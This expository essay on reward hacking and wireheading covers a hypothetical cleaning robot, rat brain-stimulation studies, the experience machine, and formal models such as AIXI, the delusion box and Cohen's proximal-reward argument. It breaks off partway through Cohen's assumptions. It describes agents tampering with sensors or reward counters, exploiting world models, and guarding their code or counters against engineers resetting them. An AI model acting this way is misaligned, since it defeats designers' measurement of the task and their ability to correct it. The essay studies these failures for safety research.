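# Reward hacking, wireheading and the case for tying an agent's world model to sensory feedback

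## Reward, world models and sensory feedback in a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting and receiving a number, the reward, that grades the results. Training changes the agent's behaviour so that it gets more reward. The designer chooses the reward to represent a task, but it rarely does so perfectly, so an agent can score well without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. Wireheading is a form of reward hacking in which the agent interferes with whatever measures or delivers the reward. An agent that plans with an internal model of its surroundings can also choose a plan that looks good only because the model is wrong.

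One proposed safeguard is to let sensory feedback, but not reward, shape the agent's beliefs. Whether this helps depends on which part of the agent causes a failure.

### The parts of an agent

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, describes the usual setup. At each time step $t$, the world is in a state $s_t$, which the agent may be unable to read directly. The agent receives an observation $o_t$, such as a camera image, which may reveal only part of the state, and then takes an action $a_t$. The world moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action, and the agent receives a new observation.

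The agent's way of choosing actions is its policy. Formally, a policy takes the history $h_t$, meaning everything the agent has observed and done so far, and returns a probability for each possible action. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward over $T$ steps:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward function, the rule that assigns a number to what happened. In this formula, its input is the true state of the world. A working system has to compute the number from sensors and then deliver it to the agent, and either step can go wrong. The number the agent receives is the reward signal, and it may differ from the one the designer intended.

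Reward measures only how good the present moment is. A robot gets no reward while it walks to the closet for a mop, but having the mop is still a good situation because reward tends to follow it. The agent's value function is its learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation.

Some agents also have a world model, which predicts what the agent will observe next, given its actions. Zhu calls the term's meaning "surprisingly ambiguous", since researchers apply it to video generators, learned simulators and predictors that work on compressed internal representations instead of images. Here we use the term in the narrow sense of a learned predictor of observations.

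An agent can learn with or without such a predictor. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a text on language models that act, describes the standard contrast between model-free and model-based learning. A model-free agent learns the best actions directly from interaction with its environment. A model-based agent also uses that feedback to train a model of how the environment behaves, which it then uses to plan. A model-free cleaning robot has to try a new method to find out how much reward it earns, while a model-based robot can first run the method through its world model and skip the attempt if the predictions look poor. This saves a lot of trial and error, but it adds a source of mistakes, because wrong predictions can produce bad plans.

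Language models do not fit this scheme well. They learn to predict the next piece of text, and because text describes events, actions and their consequences, Zhu suggests that they may pick up an implicit world model. This world model has no separate component, so when developers later train the language model with reward, they adjust the same network that holds it. This makes it much harder to keep reward from influencing the beliefs than in a robot with a distinct predictor.

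The essay *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* warns against saying that an agent that plans "wants" reward, because such an agent is generally trying to do something other than maximise the reward signal. Reward shaped its value function during training, but the value function may have come to assign high value to clean floors, for example, rather than to the reward they earned. A trained agent will therefore not necessarily use a trick that would earn reward.

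### A cleaning robot and its camera

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) illustrated several kinds of accident with a fictional office-cleaning robot. They noted that if the robot's reward depends on finding no messes, it might disable its own vision or cover the messes with something it cannot see through. The robot cannot directly measure whether the office is clean, so both it and its reward function must rely on imperfect perception. In principle, some reward function over actions and observations is always equivalent to the true objective, but Amodei and colleagues add that it often involves long-term dependencies too complicated to use. Designers therefore settle for a simpler reward function.

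Suppose they settle on giving the robot one point for every minute in which its camera image shows no dirt. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) write the intended reward as $R^*(s)$, which depends on the true state (here, the floor), and the implemented reward as $\tilde{R}(o)$, which depends on the observation (here, the image). Training increases $\tilde{R}$.

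In this example, the robot has an hour and can choose among four plans. The figures below are invented and assume it follows its chosen plan for the whole hour.

| Plan | Points the world model predicts | Points received | Dirt left in the office | Do the images contradict the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mop for 20 minutes | 40 | 40 | None | No |
| Push the dirt into a cupboard (5 minutes) | 55 | 55 | All of it | No |
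| Tape over the camera lens (1 minute) | 59 | 59 | All of it | No |
| Push the dirt under the rug (5 minutes) | 55 | 10 | All of it | Yes, from minute 16 |

The cupboard plan is ordinary reward hacking. The lens is clear and the reward function works as written, but its designers wrote a rule about visible dirt when they cared about all dirt. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) describes another household robot with the same mismatch. The true reward gives that robot 1 for cleaning the attic and 2 for cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. The stand-in reward gives 1 for the attic and 0 for the other two rooms together, so it ranks the worse job above the better one.

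Taping the lens is wireheading, because a black image shows no dirt and the agent earns points whatever happens on the floor. Africa and Ting prove a small result about such cases. Suppose the manipulating action is always available and always brings the maximum reward of 1, while honest work never brings an expected reward above some lower figure $r_{\text{task}}$, as in an office where new dirt keeps appearing. An agent that works honestly for one step can expect at most $r_{\text{task}}$ for that step and at most 1 for each later step, whereas an agent that always manipulates gets 1 at every step. Manipulation therefore beats honest work by at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$, however much the agent weighs the future.

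It is a strong assumption that an agent can trick its sensors permanently and with no drawback. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent may need the information its observations provide. For example, a robot that tapes over the camera it uses to navigate will run into furniture. This deterrent disappears if the reward function has a separate camera, because the robot can cover that one and still see where it is going.

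In the rug case, the robot's world model wrongly predicts that dirt pushed under the rug ceases to exist, so it forecasts clean images for the rest of the hour. But people walking across the rug work the dirt back out, and the camera shows it again from minute 16. The model predicted 55 points for using the rug and 40 for mopping, but using the rug actually earns 10 and mopping earns 40. This is model exploitation, which means choosing a policy that looks better in the world model than it is in the world. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines it as this kind of reversed ranking. If the dirt had stayed under the rug, the robot would really have earned the 55 points, and the rug would have been the same kind of case as the cupboard.

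### The tethering proposal

Sensory feedback consists of observations that arrive from outside the agent and can contradict its predictions. The difference between what the world model predicted and what the agent then observed is the prediction error. Tethering, as the word is used here, means any arrangement that keeps a world model answerable to sensory feedback and not to reward. A common way to do this is to train the model, whose adjustable parameters are $\theta$, to make the following quantity small:

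$$-\log p_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

The penalty is large when the model gave a low probability to the observation that arrived. Reward does not appear in the expression, so a false prediction held with a given confidence incurs the same penalty whether it was pleasant or unpleasant.

Designers might let reward train an agent's beliefs mostly because it already trains everything else in the agent. *Is RL involved in sensory processing*, an essay about brains, argues that if reward for looking at beautiful ocean scenes trained the visual system, the system would drift towards parsing any scene as a beautiful ocean scene. The essay calls this wishful thinking and holds that predictive learning does not have the problem. The office robot could go wrong in the same way. If points trained the part that interprets images, that part could learn to read crumbs as carpet pattern. The robot's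 picture of the room would then contain no crumbs, even though light from them still reached the lens. This resembles motivated reasoning in humans, in which wanting a conclusion biases the reasoning towards it.

Tethering works best on the plan to sweep dirt under the rug. At minute 16 the model predicts a bare floor, but the camera shows crumbs. Training on that error lowers the probability the model gives to swept-under dirt vanishing. The forecast for the rug plan drops, so the next time the robot plans, it ranks mopping higher. However, the robot had to carry out the bad plan to learn that it was bad. The harm here was only an hour of crumbs, but some mistakes leave no chance to try again.

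Tethering also corrects overly optimistic predictions better than overly pessimistic ones. If the model overestimates a plan, the robot tries the plan and observes evidence against the prediction. But if the model wrongly predicts that the mop will smear a certain stain, the robot leaves the mop in the closet, no observation contradicts the prediction, and the error can last indefinitely. Tethering corrects beliefs only about things the agent observes, so the agent also needs to explore.

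Accurate observations may never reveal the dirt hidden in the cupboard, because the camera can't see through the closed door and the robot gains nothing by opening it. If someone does open it, a robot whose model had lost track of the dirt would get a prediction error and correct its belief about where the dirt is, while one whose model had kept track would get no error. Either way, the reward function still favors images without dirt, and the robot can shut the door again. Correcting its beliefs therefore doesn't remove its reason to hide the dirt.

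Putting tape over the lens corrupts the feedback itself. The robot correctly predicts that tape will bring a black image and a steady flow of points, so taping produces no error to learn from. If anything, a more accurate world model makes the trick easier to find. Once the tape is on, the images contain no information about the floor. Worse, the robot might tape up a photograph of a clean floor. A world model that keeps learning from the camera would then learn from the photograph, and this feedback would make its beliefs about the real room less accurate. (Theorists have an extreme version, the delusion box, an imagined device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them.) An agent could avoid being misled if its model remembered the tape and treated the later images as worthless. It would then hold a true belief about the floor, but its reward function would still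 depend on the images, so it would still have a reason to leave the tape in place.

### Where authors draw the lines

Researchers classify these cases differently. Amodei and colleagues describe reward hacking as "a generalization of the wireheading problem" and reserve "wireheading" for tampering with the physical machinery that computes reward, such as the sensor that counts the score of a board game. They classify their robot that closes its eyes separately, under goals that the agent can only partly observe. Everitt and colleagues prefer the term reward tampering, which covers inappropriate influence on the reward process but excludes "gaming" a badly written reward function. They distinguish changing the reward function from changing the information it receives, and the taped lens is an example of the second.

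Africa and Ting treat wireheading as a subset of reward hacking, but they distinguish it from ordinary reward hacking because the remedies differ. The remedy for ordinary reward hacking is a better-specified reward, while the remedy for wireheading is an architecture in which the agent does not control its reward signal and cannot gain control of it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), uses the terms more loosely. It lists reward tampering, specification gaming and several other terms as synonyms or close relatives of reward hacking, and its classification puts reward tampering, the rewriting of tests and camera-angle tricks on the same level.

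This section uses these terms much as Africa and Ting do. Reward hacking is the broad term for getting high reward in a way the designer did not intend. Wireheading is the kind of reward hacking in which the agent raises the reward signal by interfering with how the system measures or delivers reward, whether at the sensor, in the code or on the wire between them. This section uses "reward tampering" where the technical literature does. It treats model exploitation separately because the agent typically ends up with less reward than its model predicted, and that reward is not high.

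A robot that parks facing a clean wall is a borderline case of wireheading. It has damaged nothing, but it has controlled what its camera shows. Everitt and colleagues suggest testing whether the agent has pushed the relationship between the task and the observations beyond the range its designers intended. That range normally includes turning the head but not taping over the lens, so the wall-facing robot is reward hacking but not wireheading.

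Several kinds of evidence bear on different questions about these failures and the effects of tethering. Studies of electrical brain stimulation show what living learners do when an experimenter gives them direct access to something like a reward signal, though the analogy to artificial agents needs care. Thought experiments help distinguish an agent that cares about the signal from one that cares about what the signal stands for. Proofs hold wherever their assumptions hold, so readers need to check those assumptions first, such as the free, permanent trick in Africa and Ting's result. A design argument can show that an arrangement would remove the incentive to tamper, but someone still has to build it. Case reports from games and robots establish that a failure has happened at least once, but they are weak evidence of how often it happens, since people write up the striking cases. Controlled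 experiments are the best guide to causes. Africa and Ting had language models grade their own answers and varied whether the grade served as the reward, which isolates the effect of that link, albeit in two fairly small models. Observations of frontier and deployed systems cover the agents that matter most at present, but outsiders can seldom see how developers trained them, and so can seldom tell a false belief from a badly chosen reward.

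## Brain stimulation and the wireheading thought experiment

The idea of wireheading goes back to rats that could send electric current into their own brains. In autumn 1953 James Olds, a psychologist newly arrived at McGill University in Montreal, tried to place an electrode in a rat's reticular activating system, a brainstem network involved in arousal. Milner (2014), in *The History of Neuroscience in Autobiography*, recalls that after each bout of stimulation the rat sniffed around the place where it had happened, and went back there if Olds moved it away. Peter Milner, then a graduate student, was sceptical and built a box with a lever to test whether the rat would work for the current. The rat quickly passed the test. An X-ray then showed that the tip of the electrode was near the septal area, well forward of the target.

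### Rats at the lever

For their 1954 paper, Olds and Milner put electrodes in various parts of 15 rats' brains and let each rat press a lever for a brief current. SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, a set of revision notes, reproduces the results. The four rats with septal electrodes responded 75–92% of the time when the lever worked and 6–21% of the time when the current was off. Two rats with electrodes in the medial geniculate, part of the hearing pathway, never pressed while the lever worked, which suggests that they disliked the current. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* explains that the percentages are the share of 30-second intervals with at least one press, so a rat could score 100% by pressing only twice a minute.

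Olds (1958) later reported, in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, about 200 presses an hour with electrodes in the anterior forebrain, around 5,000 in the posterior hypothalamus and as many as 7,000 in one part of the midbrain. A rat that got no current stepped on the pedal about 25 times in its first hour, because the pedal lay in front of the box's only opening, and about five times an hour or less after that. Rewarding sites were also common. Of 76 electrodes that Olds scattered through the midbrain and forebrain, 36 led rats to stimulate themselves and 11 led them to avoid the current.

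To reach a second lever for more brain stimulation, the rats crossed a grid that gave their feet increasingly painful shocks. Well-fed rats running for stimulation endured far stronger shocks than rats running for food after 24 hours without eating.

### Whether the rats starved

In the long sessions that Olds described, one rat with a hypothalamic electrode pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, then resumed at the same rate. A rat with a septal electrode pressed 1,000 times when it had an hour a day, and no more than that in total when it had 24 hours. These outcomes are less dramatic than the popular version of the story, in which the rats pressed until they died. AISafety.info, which publishes introductory articles on AI safety, repeats the claim that some died of hunger or thirst.

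Better evidence for the claim comes from experiments that made rats choose between brain stimulation and water or food. Rossi and Stutz (1978), in *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, gave 16 rats a half-hour session each day with two levers, one for brain stimulation and one for water. The rats had no other access to water. In a later round, food replaced the water. Eight of the rats almost entirely neglected both water and food, while the other eight kept drinking and eating at a steady rate. Seven of the eight that neglected water and food, and none of the others, had electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of fibres running through the hypothalamus.

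Some rats will give up food they badly need for brain stimulation, but the short sessions matter, because time spent pressing the stimulation lever left less time to press the food lever. Valenstein and Beer reported in 1964 that rats with food and stimulation available 24 hours a day kept eating and maintained their weight.

The reason the eight rats neglected their food matters for the tethering proposal. Spies had suggested in 1965 that the current triggered the brain's signals of food intake. On this account, the rat starved because its brain registered a meal it had not eaten. Rossi and Stutz tested this by taping each rat's pattern of self-stimulation and replaying it into the rat's brain while only the food or water lever worked. The replayed current did not significantly reduce eating or drinking. The rats apparently stayed hungry and thirsty throughout, and pressed for stimulation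 because they preferred it. If so, more accurate information about their stomachs would not have saved them.

### Human patients, and wanting without liking

People, unlike rats, can explain why they stimulate their own brains. In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), the psychiatrist Robert Heath described two patients who could press buttons to stimulate several sites in their own brains. He concluded that people will press at high rates for reasons other than pleasure. One patient favoured a button that made him irritable, and kept pressing it because he felt that he was about to recover a memory.

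Heath's group also found that one subject would keep pressing at the same rate after they had secretly turned the current off, for as many as 2,000 presses, until they told him to stop. He had not eaten for seven hours and kept glancing at a tray of food, and he later said he had known he could stop to eat. By contrast, the first rat in the lever box pressed about seven times after the current went off and then fell asleep, according to a 1956 article by Olds excerpted in HedWeb's *James Olds*. The man was probably doing what he thought the experimenters wanted, so his number of presses is weak evidence of how rewarding the current was.

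*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (1986), by Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, describes the best-known case of compulsive use. A 48-year-old woman had an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and stimulating it brought erotic sensations. According to Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), at the worst times she stimulated herself all day, neglected her hygiene and her family, and developed a chronic ulcer on the finger that turned the dial. She often tampered with the device to get a stronger current. At times she begged for someone to limit her access to it, but each time she soon demanded it back.

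Neuroscientists now separate wanting, the pull towards a reward, from liking, the pleasure of having it. Kent Berridge and Elliot Valenstein supplied some of the evidence in 1991. Rats make recognisable faces at tastes they like and dislike, and stimulating the hypothalamus made rats eat more, but their faces showed no more enjoyment of the food. Lever pressing measures wanting, but Norgren (2015) points out in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* that psychologists in the 1950s treated reinforcement as the same thing as reward, and reward as pleasure. A Montreal newspaper announced the discovery of a brain "pleasure area" before Olds and Milner had published anything. Milner later noted that rats that could control the length of the stimulation switched it off after a few seconds. He wondered whether the current might be unpleasant from the start and the rat somehow compelled to turn it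 on again.

Electrical stimulation of the brain could drive a rat to press a lever without giving it pleasure. A reward signal can likewise shape an artificial agent's behavior whether or not the agent feels anything, so comparing the two does not require assuming that machines have feelings.

### How the word reached AI

"Wirehead" comes from science fiction. In Larry Niven's Known Space stories, a wirehead is a person with an implant that stimulates the brain's pleasure centres, and most wireheads die of self-neglect. WordDisk's *Wirehead (science fiction)* traces the character to "Death by Ecstasy", a story that centres on a wirehead's death and first appeared in 1969 as "The Organleggers", but this does not prove that Niven used the word there. By 2001 the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky was using "wireheading" in *Creating Friendly AI* for a way an AI's goals could fail.

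Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, calls the 1954 study "the original wireheading paper". The label is retrospective, since Olds and Milner wrote about positive reinforcement, and it hides a change in what "wireheading" means. Niven's wireheads are people who use an implant on themselves, while AI researchers usually mean a machine that interferes with its own reward. AISafety.info also describes a use in which an AI told to make people happy does it by drugging them or stimulating their brains.

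### The thought experiment

AISafety.info asks readers to picture a counter in the agent's head that determines how satisfied the agent is. The argument can use the office robot and runs as follows:

1. The robot's counter goes up when the office is clean. The robot ranks its plans by how high it expects the counter to go.
2. While learning how its surroundings work, the robot also learns how the counter works: it is a number in memory, and a certain command can change it.
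3. The robot compares plans. Mopping raises the counter slowly. The command sets it to the maximum at once and keeps it there.
4. The robot gives the command.
5. From then on, dirt has no effect on the counter, so it has no effect on how the robot ranks its plans. The robot may still care about a power cut, or about an engineer who might reset the number.

The last step makes the outcome dangerous. A robot that simply stops working is a nuisance, but a powerful one might act to keep people from interfering with its counter.

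As with the taped lens, the robot need not be mistaken about the dirt. The premise doing the work is in step 1, that the robot ranks plans by the counter, and researchers dispute whether training on reward produces agents like that. Suppose the robot instead ranks plans by how clean it expects the floor to be. In symbols, with $c$ for the counter's value and $u(s)$ for the worth of a state of the world $s$, the two robots choose the action $a$ that maximises

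$$\mathbb{E}[c \mid a] \quad\text{or}\quad \mathbb{E}[u(s) \mid a].$$

Both robots can have the same world model and make the same predictions about the command. The robot that maximises $u$ predicts that the command would fill the counter but leave the floor dirty, so it keeps mopping.

### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick put a similar choice to people in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He described a machine that could give you any experience you liked. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, and it would seem to you that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. You could choose the experiences in advance, and once inside you would not know you were in the tank. Nozick expected people to refuse. He argued that we want to do certain things and be a certain sort of person, not just have the experience of doing so. If he is right,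 how a life feels from the inside is not all that matters.

Unlike the rat's electrode, which gave the rat no false picture of its box, the machine would replace everything a person perceives, much like the photograph of a clean floor taped over the robot's camera. Someone in the tank would sincerely believe that the novel existed.

An agent that values states of the world decides whether to enter the machine before it forms that belief, using the values it has then, so the belief doesn't count in the machine's favour. It predicts that its body will be in a tank, that there will be no novel and no friend, and that its future self will be wrong about both. It ranks that outcome low, however contented its future self will be. Hibbard gives much the same reason for not taking up methamphetamine. The refusal depends on an accurate world model, since an agent that wrongly expected the tank to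 get its novel written might climb in.

People may not refuse to plug in for Nozick's reason. When Dan Weijers (2014) put the traditional question to students, 84% declined, but many gave reasons that the scenario was meant to rule out, such as the risk of the machine breaking down. Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along, and to choose between staying and returning to their real lives. When the real life was that of a prisoner, 87% chose to stay. When he told them only that it was very different, 46% stayed, and even when it was that of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, half did. If contact with reality were most people's overriding concern, far more of them should have left. De Brigard attributes the results to status quo bias, a preference for whatever one already has.

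Weijers then tried to remove this bias by asking about a stranger who had spent half his life in a machine and half outside it. Respondents split almost evenly on what the stranger should do.

These results remove much of the support Nozick drew from the expected refusal, because attachment to a familiar life and distrust of machinery partly explain it. They do not show that people care only about experience, since about half of De Brigard's students would have left a familiar life for one they knew nothing about, despite status quo bias. In any case, the surveys concern what humans value, while the argument about the agent is that it will stay out of the machine if it ranks outcomes by states of the world and understands what the machine does.

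### From the rat to an artificial agent

The rat experiments show that a reward signal can reinforce behaviour even without the things it normally accompanies. Electrical current in the right part of the brain strengthened whatever the rat had just done, although it brought no food, water or mate. There is good reason to expect the same of an artificial agent that learns by trial and error, once it stumbles on an action that raises its reward signal.

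The parallel between these rats and an artificial agent is limited. Olds found that hunger raised the rate of lever pressing at some electrode sites and male hormones raised it at others, and he inferred that several reward systems serve different drives. Some of his rats also seemed to become sated. An artificial agent typically has a single reward number and doesn't become sated unless a designer builds that in.

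The bigger gap is that an experimenter had installed the electrode and connected it to the pedal, and the rat found the connection by accident. Before any current flowed, the rat showed no interest in the pedal beyond stepping on it to look outside. Milner reports that even after experiencing the stimulation, most rats ignored the lever the next day until someone gave them a free burst of current. But when Olds had rats run a maze for stimulation, their average time on the first run of the day, before they had received any current that day, fell from over 100 seconds to 12 over four days. Those rats do seem to have been heading for a reward they expected, though they had all received it before.

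These experiments therefore did not test the case of an artificial agent that has never pressed its lever. If the agent learns only from what it has tried, it may be no more inclined to press the lever than the rat was at the start, and the practical danger is that it will come across the lever while exploring. An agent with a good world model could predict what the lever does without pressing it. Whether it would then press the lever depends on how it ranks the futures it predicts, which no one varied in the rats.

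## Formal models of agents that can alter their own inputs

Theorists have worked out mathematically how an agent with an excellent world model behaves when it can foresee the effect of interfering with its own inputs, which the experiments on rats could not show. They usually start from AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000.

### AIXI

Hutter's *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* combines two older theories. Decision theory gives the best action for someone who already knows the probabilities that govern the world. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction shows how to predict a sequence without knowing what generates it, but assumes that the observer cannot influence the sequence. The resulting agent, AIXI, has to learn how the world works while acting in it.

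It treats the world as an unknown computer program that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations. At the start every possible program is a candidate, and shorter programs get more weight: a program $q$ that is $|q|$ bits long gets $2^{-|q|}$, so one that is three bits shorter than another counts for eight times as much. After each observation, AIXI discards every program that would have produced something else. The weight that remains after a history $h$ is

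$$\xi(h) = \sum_{q \in Q_h} 2^{-|q|}$$

where $Q_h$ is the set of programs consistent with everything so far. The share of the weight that would survive a given observation is the probability AIXI assigns to it. To choose an action, AIXI looks ahead through the possible futures, adds up the reward in each, weights the totals by probability and takes the action with the highest expected total.

Nobody can run AIXI, because no computer can carry out its sum over all programs. Aslanides (2016) notes in *AIXIJS* that it can also explore too little to find the best behaviour, and that a bad choice of starting weights can make it perform poorly. AIXI is still useful here because, when it does something its designers would hate, a shortage of computing power is not the reason.

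AIXI already satisfies the proposal to tether an agent's world model to sensory feedback. It receives reward as part of its observations, so it discards any program that mispredicts reward, just as it would for mispredicting anything else. A program gains nothing by predicting a *high* reward. AIXI's beliefs therefore follow the evidence, without wishful thinking, which makes it a good test of how much tethering helps.

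### The delusion box

In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave agents modelled on AIXI a way to tamper with their own senses. Each observation $o^e_t$ from the world passes through a device, the delusion box, before it reaches the agent:

$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

At each step, the agent writes the function $d_t$ as one part of its action and sends the other part to the world. At first the box passes everything through unchanged, and the agent doesn't know the box is there. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become as confident of the box's existence as their argument requires.

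They compared four agents that learn and plan in the same way but differ in what counts as success.

| Agent | What counts as success | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A high reward number in the observation | Sets the number to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that pass a test for the goal | Produces the shortest sequence that passes |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of the next observation | Produces a sequence it can predict |
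| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible worlds as it can | Mostly leaves it alone |

Suppose the reward-seeker's rewards run from 0 to 1. Let $P$ be the probability the agent gives to the box existing, and let $r$ be the reward it expects if the box exists but the agent doesn't use it.

- If it tries the box, it gets 1 if the box exists and at worst 0 if not, so it expects at least $P$.
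- If it works honestly, it gets $r$ if the box exists and at best 1 if not, so it expects at most $Pr + (1 - P)$.

Trying the box is certain to look better once $P > Pr + 1 - P$, which rearranges to

$$P > \frac{1}{2 - r}.$$

An agent that expects a reward of 0.5 from honest work will use the box once it is about 67% sure that the box exists ($1/1.5$), and one that expects 0.9 will wait until it is about 91% sure ($1/1.1$). A higher reward for honest work delays the switch but doesn't prevent it, as long as $r$ is below 1 and evidence for the box keeps accumulating.

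These figures are upper limits on the probability at which the agent switches, because the calculation makes the assumptions least favourable to trying the box, namely that a failed attempt earns nothing and that honest work in a world without a box earns the maximum reward. If honest work earns $r$ in either world, the threshold drops to $r$, or 50% and 90% in the two examples. If a failed attempt also loses the agent no reward, any probability above zero is enough.

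The reward-seeker overwrites only the reward number and leaves the rest of the observation unchanged. An office robot of this kind would still see the dirty floor. Ring and Orseau compare its behaviour to drug use, except that the agent keeps its ability to reason and take in information.

Aslanides built small working approximations of AIXI and put one in a maze, where it had to find a tile that dispensed reward. Another tile would alter the agent so that everything it perceived was maximally rewarding. At first the agent searched normally. When the self-modification tile came within the six steps it could plan ahead, it stopped searching and went straight there. Unlike Olds's rats, it did this because it predicted the effect. Once modified, it did nothing useful.

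The goal-seeker has a goal instead of a reward signal, but Ring and Orseau define that goal as a test on observations. The agent values reaching it sooner, and each step of delay halves the value. Suppose that cleaning the office takes ten steps, while using the box to show the agent a convincing series of images of a clean office takes three. Cleaning is then worth at most $2^{-10}$ and the box at least $P \times 2^{-3}$, so the agent uses the box once $P$ exceeds $2^{-7}$, or about 0.8%. This threshold is low mostly because the agent discounts delayed outcomes so steeply. The underlying problem is that the goal depends on what the agent observes rather than on whether the office is clean, and Hibbard's model-based utility functions are meant to fix this.

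The knowledge-seeker tries to shrink the set of programs that fit its history. It can use images that it wrote itself to confirm that a box exists, but it can't learn anything more from them about the world behind the box. That world is more complicated, so the agent can learn more from it, and constant use of the box would cut the agent off from it. Ring and Orseau make this argument for an idealised agent that already knows how the world will respond to each action. They expect similar behaviour from a version that has to learn those responses. They call their results "statements" and support them with "arguments", rather than presenting theorems with proofs.

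### Why paying for accurate predictions backfires

The prediction-seeker matters most for tethering. It earns a point each time it correctly predicts its next observation. In a complicated world, it will make many errors before it learns the pattern, but fewer before it discovers the delusion box. Once it thinks the box probably exists, it programs the box to emit something easy to predict, such as an endless black image, which blocks out observations that might have surprised it. The prediction-seeker has to replace its whole observation and so can no longer see the world, whereas the reward-seeker only had to change one number.

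The tethering penalty, $-\log p_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$, can shrink in two ways. Training can change the parameters $\theta$ so that the model better predicts what happens, or the agent can choose an action $a_t$ that makes the next observation easy to predict. For example, an office robot rewarded for accurate forecasts would tape over its lens and correctly predict blackness every time. It could also get most of that reward by parking in front of a blank wall.

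Tying an agent's world model to sensory feedback works only if prediction error adjusts the model and the agent chooses its actions by some other criterion. Rewarding the agent for accurate predictions gives it a new reason to cut off the feedback meant to correct it.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a special case they analyse, the only alternative to the reward-seeker's code is a "simpleton" program that sets the box's output to zero. The reward-seeker's best strategy in this case is identical to that of an agent that aims only to survive, because it already has all the reward it can get and can lose it only if its code changes. Protecting its code is harder for the prediction-seeker, which must observe the world to see threats coming and is surprised by what it observes. The goal-seeker might first make itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating,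 and only then use the box. The knowledge-seeker also has to protect its code, but it keeps exploring because it learns nothing from survival alone.

### Knowledge-seeking agents and noise

Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeker might be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence. Orseau had proposed this kind of agent in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* as one that needs no teacher or reward and aims only to explore its world optimally. He proved that it eventually does so for a certain class of planning horizons.

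The early version has a weakness when the world contains randomness. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) separates two kinds of knowledge-seeker. An entropy-seeking agent looks for observations it finds improbable, while an information-seeking agent looks for observations that will change its beliefs. If $w(\nu)$ is the weight the agent first gives to a possible world $\nu$, and $w(\nu \mid h)$ is the weight after the history $h$, they maximise respectively

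$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log \xi(h)\right] \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_\nu w(\nu \mid h) \log \frac{w(\nu \mid h)}{w(\nu)}\right].$$

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that seeking entropy and seeking information coincide in a deterministic environment, because the agent's only source of uncertainty is its own ignorance. The two aims differ when the agent can watch a fair coin being tossed. Every toss carries one bit of entropy, however many came before, so an entropy-seeking agent can watch forever. An information-seeking agent stops once it knows that the coin is fair, because further tosses don't change its beliefs.

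Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, introduced the information-seeking version. They showed that it doesn't mistake noise for information and that it avoids traps from which it could never escape. It also learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take, so its world model ends up correct about more than its own habits. Aslanides tested both kinds in a maze with one tile that produced random observations. The entropy-seekers got hooked on the noise and stopped exploring, while the information-seeker explored normally. (Animated scenery has distracted trained agents in much the same way.)

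Neither kind of knowledge-seeking agent would be much use as a cleaner. An information-seeking robot in the office would open the cupboard, lift the rug and test the mop on the curtains, but it would have no reason to leave the floor clean. It is indifferent to the delusion box because its only goal is to have accurate beliefs. If it were also given a task, the question of where that task is defined would arise again.

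### Two explanations of the same reward

AIXI is defined to maximize the reward number. By contrast, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, considered an agent that has to infer what its reward depends on. They imagined a magic box, unrelated to the delusion box, whose screen shows how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera films the screen, software reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The number on the screen is always right, so a badly written reward function cannot be the cause of what follows.

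In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes two hypotheses the agent could form. Under the "distal" model, reward equals the number on the screen, while under the "proximal" model, it equals the number the camera sees. As long as nothing comes between the screen and the camera, the two numbers are the same, so both models fit the agent's whole history perfectly and further watching won't show which is correct.

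An experiment can test whether reward depends on the number on the screen (the distal model) or the number the camera sees (the proximal model). Suppose the screen shows 0.4 and the agent holds a slip of paper reading 0.9 in front of the camera. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.4 and the proximal model predicts 0.9. The agent receives 0.9, which refutes the distal model. No experiment could refute the proximal model, because every reward reaches the agent through the camera. The agent may therefore conclude that the sending of the reward itself pleased its designers, and Cohen and colleagues write that "no observation can refute that".

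The argument rests on six assumptions, and Cohen is open about where some of them fail.

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would. Some narrow tasks don't require this, but Cohen thinks that much economically valuable work does, because the agent has to learn on the job what counts as success.
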